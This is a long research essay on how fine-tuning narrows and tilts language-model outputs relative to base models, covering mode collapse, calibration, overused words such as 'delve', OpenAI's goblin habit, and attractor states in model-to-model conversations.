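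Rare behavior takes many samples to measure. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the log-ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version to make such behavior more common. Suppose fine-tuning cut the probability of a harmful token from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Applying the reverse change to the base model multiplies the token's weight by ten, which gives a probability of about 9 percent after rescaling. The researcher knows the original and amplified probabilities, so she can weight each amplified sample to recover the original rate. The method needs both models, and Kocher and colleagues warn that amplifying too strongly makes the text incoherent.

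With thousands of stories, another language model usually judges which ones are set at sea. Suppose this judge recognizes 90 percent of sea stories and wrongly labels 2 percent of the others as sea stories. True shares of 5 and 15 percent then appear as 6.4 and 15.2 percent, and the log-ratio shrinks from 1.10 to 0.87. It is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the two models' stories. If both models write 5 percent sea stories, but the fine-tuned model's flowery style raises the judge's false labels from 2 to 6 percent, that model's apparent share is 10.2 percent, which gives a log-ratio of 0.47 when there is no real departure. The error would probably persist across requests and wordings, so the direction test wouldn't detect it. The researcher can check for it by having people label a sample of stories from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

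## Lost diversity and lost calibration after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models tend to give fewer different answers than base models, and to be more confident in those answers than their accuracy justifies. GPT-4o's long run of 42s is an example of the loss of diversity, which is called mode collapse. Loss of diversity and loss of calibration are probably the best-documented departures from a reference distribution. What they show about preferences depends on whether fine-tuning shifts a model toward particular content or only makes already likely outputs more likely.

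### A result from 2022 and its correction

A 2022 post on a research forum popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared davinci, an early base model from OpenAI, with text-davinci-002, a later model that follows instructions. When the prompt asked for a whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42. For text-davinci-002, one number was usually clearly the most likely, most often 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of 10 to 70 percent. If the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the most likely answer was the highest number on the die.

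Prose also became less varied. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question. The post reports that when some words in the middle of a reply were changed and the model continued from there, it often returned to almost the same closing sentence, which left the matter up to the individual. Flint's definition of optimization requires this kind of recovery from disturbance.

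The post attributed all this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI had not used that method for text-davinci-002. It had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and found that it did not converge on 97 when given the original prompt. The base model, davinci, did not have consistently higher entropy than the fine-tuned models across four prompts for random numbers. It also produced one of the original examples, a story whose narrator keeps walking out, in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature. The follow-up suggested that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such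 penalty.

This only partly rules out reinforcement learning as the cause. An OpenAI researcher said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If reinforcement learning had made some of those models less diverse, supervised training on their outputs would have made the new model less diverse too. The test was also small, with only four prompts asking for a number. One commenter objected that sameness that develops over a long text may not show up in the entropy of the next token, as when every story reaches a wedding party by a different route.

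OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which came out after the follow-up, did find that the model's probabilities on test questions matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning than before. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since tested calibration across many models that outsiders can examine.

### Confidence in an answer's meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports more than 650 experiments testing its theory that cross-entropy loss produces calibration. The experiments used models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, and tested them on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions.

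A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of any one sentence is a poor measure of confidence. The researchers instead sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70 percent. If the model is well calibrated, its most common answer should be right for about 70 percent of the questions with that confidence.

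Nearly all base models that answered with a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many fine-tuned models were not, and they were usually overconfident. Among three models in the Mistral-7B family, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also undergone direct preference optimization. This comparison helps isolate the cause, and its result is what one would expect from the loss functions, but it covers only one family of models.

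Base models can lose calibration without fine-tuning. On math problems, they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the model's confidence in its most common answer is 60 percent, but across such problems that answer is almost always right. According to the paper, training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can tell, from the question alone, how often it will give that answer. It usually can't when the answer depends on a long calculation. So even a base model is an unreliable baseline for the final answers of long reasoning.

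Overconfidence by itself is poor evidence of a preference, because sharpening alone makes a calibrated model overconfident in whichever answer was already ahead.

### Marbles in a bag

A prompt that states the odds of each outcome gives the model a task distribution to match. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) describes someone taking a marble, without looking, from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 50.2 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

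Sharpening odds of 99 to 98 into that figure would require raising the probabilities to a power of about 570. At that power, sharpening is the same as always choosing the larger number.

The full test had 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 problems about other situations (such as lightning striking one of two kinds of tree), and 4,500 requests for a number from a stated range. Lovering and colleagues told the fine-tuned models to match the numbers in the prompt, but none of the 12 models matched them well. On both the marbles and the other situations, a rule that always gives the more numerous option a 70 percent probability came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models. The rule's average error on the marbles was 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the best model.

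For the eight models with base versions, entropy over the two colors in the marble problems was on average 0.50 bits lower after fine-tuning, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin flip. This difference is hard to interpret because the base models put only 30 to 54 percent of their probability on the two colors together, and the rest on other ways of continuing the sentence.

The base models' errors were also larger when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large sample of web text, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.71 on the marble problems. A base model may therefore depart from the odds in the bag because it follows how often people write each number. This correlation was reversed in most of the larger fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning did not simply exaggerate the errors already present.

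### The river of time

The narrowing also appears in answers to requests that have no correct distribution. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same one word for word.

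How striking these scores are depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported scores of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but warned that these were only a guide to the scale. A better comparison is two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored such pairs in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. They separated the ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model read the answers.

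| Pairs of answers | Share of pairs with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to a language model | 20% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, and they found at least as much similarity without it. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may share little more than the request they answered. Pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as different ideas would explain, so some convergence remains. That excess might be larger if models share a style that makes even their different ideas score as more similar, and only a comparison with human answers could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried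 to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The clearest example of a shared favorite is the comparison of time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers used a river, compared with 90.2 percent for the original models. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the original models' answers.

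People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the river may also have been the most common metaphor for time in the training text. Suppose it made up 30 percent of these metaphors and seven others made up 10 percent each. Cubing these shares and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives the river 79 percent. Strong sharpening could therefore account for the models' figure. Nobody has measured the starting shares, which are needed to show a tilt toward the river.

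Changing the prompt weakens the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics. In one, they asked the model to play a poet known for startling images, and in another, to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce. With these two, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which chance could explain, and the labeling model could not classify as many of the answers. Still, the models could produce the less common metaphors, and did so more often when asked for something unusual.

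### Raters who favor the familiar

People who compare answers may give better marks to text that reads as familiar, a tendency known as *typicality bias*. Its effect follows from Korbak and colleagues' formula for training with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α measures how much raters favor the familiar. The optimal probability of the answer is then proportional to

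(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so when all the answers are equally good, training squares their probabilities, which is pure sharpening. This happens even if no rater likes any particular answer, as long as each rater slightly prefers the more predictable of two equally good ones.

Fine-tuning can also tilt a model toward what raters find familiar when that differs from what is probable under the base model. A contributor to the 2022 discussion explained ChatGPT's habit of rhyming this way. Almost anyone can hear whether a poem rhymes, but free verse is harder to judge, so rhymed poems presumably got better ratings. The contributor cited an experiment in which GPT models imitated Walt Whitman, who did not rhyme. Even after a prompt with 17 of Whitman's poems, only about a quarter of the results dropped the rhymes and regular stanzas. A good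 predictor of text would surely have continued in free verse more often. The raters' role is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the ratings, but the push toward rhyme is specific to a kind of content.

### An objective with a narrow optimum

Training can make a model's answers less varied even if the raters have no bias toward familiar answers. Suppose a model knows ten jokes that are equally funny and equally likely, and the reward model happens to score one of them 0.05 higher than the rest. The optimal model tells that joke 15 percent of the time if β = 0.1, and 94 percent of the time if β = 0.01. The reward model scores each joke separately, so telling the same one to every user does not lower the language model's reward. An exact tie would leave the jokes at 10 percent each, but a network trained on human judgments will seldom produce exact ties.

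Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. Agreement was lower among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any two measures correlate less when one barely varies. But the jokes example requires only that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and this seems very likely.

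Accidental differences in reward would produce tilts rather than sharpening, since the joke that happened to score higher need not have been the most likely one before fine-tuning. Such a tilt could be large and persist in every rewording of the request for a joke, so it would meet the departure criterion. Yet it would have begun as an error of 0.05 in the reward model's score, and repeating the training with a different reward model could produce a different favorite.

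### Phrases that hold a long answer together

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, the paper that LawZero cited on reinforcement learning, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) propose that the narrowing is useful. They compared fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their base models on nine collections of text. The fine-tuned models were worse at predicting the next token on all of them, even on collections of chatbot conversations. Further training on those same collections did not close the gap.

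They also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They restricted the base model more tightly to its most likely tokens so that both models would have a similar variety of short phrases. On average, the fine-tuned model's most common ten-token sequence for a prompt still appeared in 60 percent of its answers to that prompt. When the researchers lined up the answers, they found *anchor spans*, stretches of at least 30 characters that recur at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. The base model's answers had no comparable structure.

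Li and colleagues argue that a model needs such fixed points to write a long, coherent text. If each token has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining the answer, a 300-token answer has only a 22 percent chance of avoiding such an error. A model can improve its chances by writing text whose continuation it can predict. A predictor can't do this, because it has to assign every plausible continuation its proper probability. The argument matches the earlier example, in which a model rewarded for predicting its own later words learns to write "heads" every time.

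There is good evidence for anchor spans, but weaker evidence that they serve as a plan. Li and colleagues trained a simple predictor to guess a model's coming tokens from its internal activity, and it did better with fine-tuned models. As they point out, those models write more predictable text, so the predictor could do better even if the models weren't planning. The anchor spans might also be opening and closing phrases that raters liked. If they do serve as a plan, though, the model departs from the training distribution for a purpose. It would favor certain sentences because they make it easier to finish a good answer, and it might have no preference for their subject.

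### When one answer is the right one

A commenter on the 2022 post thought that much of the effect was simply what users want. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for it is 80 percent, a text predictor might say "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" otherwise, while an assistant should say "Probably" every time. On this view, fine-tuning teaches a model to give the answer it would have given at a temperature of zero, and multiplying all the logits by a constant would have much the same effect. The commenter accepted that fine-tuning does something slightly more complicated.

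Much of the overconfidence arises because models give their best answer every time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer, so a model that gives its best answer to a factual question all 50 times has a confidence of 100 percent. It then counts as overconfident unless it is always right, even if it would have called the answer doubtful. This explanation works less well for the marble task, where the prompt told the models to match the odds. It also can't explain why a model prefers one random number to another, since no number is the best answer.

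Several results are inconsistent with sharpening, which multiplies the logits by a constant. In the random-number test, davinci slightly favored 42, and sharpening would have strengthened that preference. But text-davinci-002 often chose 97. OpenAI probably built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's random numbers were similar to davinci's. The preference for 97 was therefore a tilt introduced by fine-tuning, although text-davinci-003 did not share it.

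Another check is to raise the temperature. If fine-tuning had only multiplied the logits by some factor, setting the temperature to that factor would restore the base model, and the answers would regain their variety before they turned into nonsense. On the question about bugs, a temperature of 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon broke down, but the model stayed close to its stock reply until then.

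Li and colleagues directly tested how models rank tokens. They gave Llama 2 models story passages with the last word missing and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. Sharpening can't change this count, which depends only on the ranking.

| Model | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, fine-tuned | Right word found, base | Right word found, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
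| Llama 2 7B | 7.62 | 9.99 | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.18 | 8.64 | 67.6% | 66.5% |

Fine-tuning changed how both models ranked words, though the larger one predicted the right word almost as often as before. The change in ranking rules out pure sharpening but does not establish a tilt toward anything in particular, because a model that had lost some of what it had learned about stories would also rank the right words lower.

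The narrowing also depends on whose text the model is continuing. On its own writing, the fine-tuned Llama 2 gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. On text by people, it gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base model did. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model's predictions very confident on familiar text rather than sharpening them uniformly. Uniform sharpening would have reduced the number of tokens with non-negligible probability on both kinds of text.

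The most specific biases appear in the marble problems. GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 versions of a problem that listed purple first and white second, even when there were more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to choose whichever color was more numerous. Llama-3.1-8B often chose the color listed second. Much of this is a bias toward a position in the sentence, which favors the other color when the researcher swaps the two.

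The swap does not remove all of GPT-4o-mini's bias against white. If the model followed the numbers strictly when white came first and never chose white when it came second, it would choose white in a quarter of all problems, compared with half for an unbiased model. That is a log-ratio of −0.69 against a color the model had no evident reason to avoid. Lovering and colleagues had no base version of GPT-4o-mini, so they could not check whether fine-tuning had caused the bias.

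## Overused words, favored themes and drifting conversations

GPT-4o-mini's bias against white marbles was easy to measure because each problem stated the correct odds. There is no known correct rate for the word "delve" in scientific abstracts, or for discussion of consciousness in conversations between two chatbots. Researchers who study overused words and recurring topics therefore have to construct an expected rate, usually from older human writing or from another model, and the conclusions they can draw depend on which baseline they choose.

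### Excess words in scientific abstracts

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues calculated, from 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. To get the expected share for 2024, they extended the change between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If a word appeared in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022, its expected share for 2024 was 1.3 percent. For declining words, they assumed the share would stay at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimates of excess conservative. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could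 already have affected it.

The selection ratio was 28 for "delves" and 13.8 for "underscores". Among common words, "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected.

A large ratio alone is not unusual, since "zika" reached 40 in 2017 because of the epidemic. But the kind of word has changed. In 2021, at the height of the COVID pandemic, 190 words passed the thresholds for excess use, and almost all of them concerned the content of the research. In 2024, 454 words passed, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs. No discovery in biology explains the increased use of style words such as "showcasing".

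If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then language models presumably helped to write at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained any word from a list. A list of ten common words gave 13.4 percent and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 percent, so they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts.

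These ratios come from a mixture of assisted and unassisted abstracts, so they understate how much the models overuse each word. If models helped with a fifth of the abstracts and "delves" appeared in the rest at the expected rate, an overall ratio of 28 would require a ratio of 136 in the assisted fifth. The ratios also reflect human choices, since authors decide which of a model's words to keep, and some may have picked up "delve" from reading assisted papers. Kobak and colleagues cannot separate these effects, although they expect the second to be small. The ratios compare the scientific literature as a whole with human writing from before ChatGPT, so they are indirect evidence about any one model.

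### Why models overuse "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries, so the human and artificial texts described the same studies. They found 21 words that the model used significantly more than the human authors did and that had also become more common in PubMed abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason.

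The model may overuse these words because they were common in its training text, in which case it would only be predicting well. Juzek and Ward could not inspect that text, so they checked preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news. The words were far rarer in all of these than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from the raters and writers whom AI companies hire in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent. That check is fairly weak, because most of their samples of national varieties contained only about a million words, so a word that people use five times per million would appear about five times.

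Juzek and Ward obtained a better baseline in a later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and had each write the rest.

| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Fine-tuned model, uses per million words | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 4.4 |
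| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 3.9 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 3.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 3.3 |

The base model wrote 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses, and log-ratios with such a small denominator are very uncertain. "Radar" is probably on the list because of a few continuations of abstracts about radar. Counting the abstracts that contain a word instead of its total uses, as Kobak and colleagues did, would show whether a rise was systematic or came from a handful of texts.

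Juzek and Ward also compared the fine-tuned model with the real second halves of the abstracts. The fine-tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. The base model and human writing have different weaknesses as baselines, so this agreement is good evidence that fine-tuning introduced the departure.

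Juzek and Ward suspected that the human feedback used in fine-tuning was responsible for the overused words, so they tested whether people prefer texts that contain them. They had the fine-tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained the best-known overused words, including "delve". From the rest, they selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the other overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the raters that companies often hire. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the version with more of the overused words.

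That is a very slight preference, but training can enlarge it. Reward models usually treat the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one text over another as the difference in reward between them. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 give a difference of 0.096. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula for training with a KL penalty of weight β, the wordier style would become 2.6 times as likely relative to the plainer one if β = 0.1, and 122 times as likely if β = 0.02. The first figure is much too small to explain an 84-fold rise in "nuanced", but the second is more than large enough. Human feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the overuse, but the experiment does not establish it, because the fine-tuned Llama had also learned from example answers. If those already contained the words, supervised training would have spread them without human feedback.

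### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI has traced one verbal habit of its models to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI did not find the increases alarming. They correspond to log-ratios of 1.01 and 0.42, with ChatGPT's earlier answers as the baseline.

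The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". That is a selection ratio of 27, compared with 0.34 for all other responses, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often on average. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly across responses.

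The instructions could explain some of this, since a playful writer might mention goblins. But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, which suggested that training was amplifying them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature outputs higher scores in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks call for more goblins than others.

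OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also appeared without them. The instructions determined how common goblins were to begin with, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 percent of Nerdy outputs, they might also have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the others. Equal proportions mean equal log-ratios, which we would expect if training had raised the score of the word "goblin" by a fixed amount in every context.

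Later training spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those outputs, they also appeared in the examples, and models trained on those examples mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

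OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

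The goblins meet the departure criterion about as well as any habit could. The shift went in one direction and appeared in unrelated settings, and sharpening can't explain it, because "goblin" is seldom the most likely word in a metaphor. The choice of baseline still matters, however. GPT-5.4's rising rate of goblin mentions departed from the human text it first learned from, but GPT-5.5 also learned from examples that contained goblins, so some of its goblins may have been accurate predictions of its combined training data. Meeting the criterion also doesn't settle whether a habit with this history amounts to a preference.

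### Wedding parties and a favorite theorist

Researchers at OpenAI had produced a far stronger fixation some years earlier. They trained a GPT model to score well with a second network that judged how positive a text was, and accidentally trained it too heavily. According to the 2022 forum discussion of mode collapse, the model's stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. They usually got there by a reasonable turn in the plot, but in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding.

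The reward was again the cause. One participant in the discussion suggested that the second network was poor at assessing sentiment and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding earned the highest score however the story began. The reward also explains why the theme was the same everywhere. The instruction-following models in that discussion had different stock answers for different prompts, presumably because their training favored answers that suited the user's request. The positivity score did not depend on the request, so it pushed the model in the same direction in every context. Prediction training, as porby argued, penalizes such a push wherever the data do not support it, but this reward reinforced it everywhere.

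The weddings stood out without a calculated baseline because hardly any body of fiction ends every story with a wedding. For a less obvious theme, the lack of a baseline is a serious problem. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the 2026 model's testing, Anthropic says the model brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When users asked about him, it replied with remarks such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It also returned to the philosopher Thomas Nagel and his essay on what it is like to be a bat.

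Anthropic offers these as anecdotes, without counts or expected rates. People who write about consciousness cite Nagel's bat very often, so a model that predicted their writing perfectly would too. Fisher comes up less often in philosophical conversation, so the model's mentions of him are a better candidate for a real departure. Counting how often the base model and other assistants mention him in the same conversations would show whether they are one. Anthropic doesn't identify anything in the model's training that caused these habits.

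### Two copies of a model in conversation

A favored theme is easier to see when a model talks to itself for a long time. In 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances and let them talk freely. The conversations had an *attractor state*, a topic or pattern they settled into from many different starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the finding from the Claude 4 system card. In more than 90 percent of the conversations, the two instances moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

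In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their experiments at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish say that conversations between two instances of Claude turned to bliss with little prompting. Fish had tried to make his instructions as neutral as he could and was startled that the conversations all followed much the same course. Bowman had written prompts meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecy he had seen in conversations that people posted online, but he got almost none of it and the bliss kept appearing. He said that if the two instances had a topic, they would discuss it until they reached a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then drift into bliss.

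The Mythos Preview card repeats the exercise with several models. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, and opened them with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in spiritual bliss 32 percent of the time, but no model from the 4.5 generation onward reached that state. Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57 percent of the time. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, and 55 percent of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the two instances could not finish.

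Some of the change in topics depends on how Anthropic categorized them. Mythos Preview's most common topic, at 50 percent, was "uncertainty", which according to the card was mostly uncertainty about its own experiences. A researcher who counted that as discussion of consciousness would find a much smaller difference between Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview.

These experiments compare Claude models only with other Claude models. Since the opening instructions were alike, any differences must come from how Anthropic trained the models, but the comparison doesn't measure how far any of them departs from what a pure predictor would write. Two AI systems that have just learned they may talk about anything are a familiar scene in science fiction, and writers are quite likely to make them wonder whether they are conscious. A base model continuing the same transcript might often do the same. The late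 stages are even harder to interpret, because a pure predictor would also be likely to continue a pattern such as two speakers exchanging a single emoji ten times in a row.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly sent only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model would choose a way to continue the conversation, often a serial story with a large cast, and develop it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two. Each story was different, but the conversations developed in a fairly consistent way, so an attractor can be the course a conversation takes as well as its subject. Many of the stories touched on loneliness, though that is an obvious theme for a story about someone who says only "hi".

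### When different models debate

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models from several companies debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favor and the other opposed. The debaters were the same model in *self-play* and different models, drawn from a set of seven, in *mixed play*. The self-play debates were the baseline for judging how a different partner changed a model's behavior.

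To see where debates ended, Ko and Geiping converted each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left differences due to the speaker. For each model, they then divided the distance between its final responses and those of the most similar other model by the spread of its own final responses. The ratio was between 1.50 and 4.08 for every model, and they took any value above 1 as a sign that the model's final responses occupied a region of their own.

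That threshold is too low. Their measure divides the average squared distance between the two models' responses by the average squared distance of one model's responses from their own center. Suppose two models both end at −1 and 1 on a line, equally often. The average squared distance between their responses is 2, and each model's scatter around its center is 1, so the ratio is 2 although the models are indistinguishable. The ratio can never fall below 1, so scores of 1.50 or 1.81 are not evidence of separate regions. But Ko and Geiping have other evidence. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the models still diverged when neither had a side to defend.

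The most convincing result concerns remarks about the conversation itself, a trait that anyone can recognize in the text. A language model scored the debates for such remarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.331, and the next model, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.116. Anthropic found the same tendency in Haiku with different instructions and without any debate. The trait also spread to other models, which commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves.

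Ko and Geiping measured such influence by how far a model's final response moved from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Haiku moved 0.27 of the distance on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Chance probably inflates both figures. If a model's self-play debate happens to end unusually far from its partner's, an ordinary debate between them will look like a move toward the partner. Chance less easily explains the large gap between the two models. No one has linked Haiku's habit to a particular reward.

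### How a small bias compounds

Scott Alexander proposed an explanation of the bliss state in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. When people had ChatGPT copy a picture, then copy the copy, hundreds of times, the people in the pictures gradually turned into caricatures of black people, whoever they had been at the start. Alexander suggested that the image generator had a bias toward adding diversity that was too slight to notice in a single picture but accumulated because each picture was the starting point for the next. Two copies of Claude in conversation also build on their own output, so a slight inclination toward spiritual subjects would accumulate in the same way.

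A small bias is enough to produce this. Suppose a theme has a 1 percent chance of appearing in the first message, or odds of 1 to 99, and each turn multiplies those odds by a constant factor.

| Turns | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 28% | 66% |
| 30 | 15% | 71% | 96% |
| 50 | 54% | 99% | over 99.9% |

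With a factor of 1.2, the first turn raises the chance only from 1 to 1.2 percent. A researcher comparing two sets of single answers would need more than 40,000 in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. After 30 turns, a few dozen conversations would be enough. Long conversations can therefore reveal a bias that ordinary testing would miss, but they also make it look much larger than it is in everyday use, where, as Alexander points out, a model asked about flatworm genetics stays on that subject.

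There are reasons to doubt the assumption of a constant factor. In Ko and Geiping's debates without assigned sides, the models settled at different opinions on the topics but did not become steadily more extreme. The bliss conversations did not intensify steadily either. Fish noted that if philosophical talk about consciousness were reinforcing itself, it should have become more and more philosophical. Instead, the conversations turned to manic joy and then to near silence.

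Feedback by itself doesn't favor any theme. If every message continued the topic of the one before, a theme that opened 1 percent of conversations would still occupy 1 percent of them at turn 30. Something has to make one direction more likely than the others. Each message might add a steady push, or some topics might be easy to enter and hard to leave. If a conversation has a constant 5 percent chance per turn of entering such a topic and never leaves it, 79 percent of conversations will be there after 30 turns. A push that compounds should produce a gradual drift in every conversation, while a topic that is hard to leave should produce sudden changes at unpredictable times. A researcher could also test how hard the bliss state is to leave by starting conversations in it and counting how many move on.

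### Character or the course of conversation

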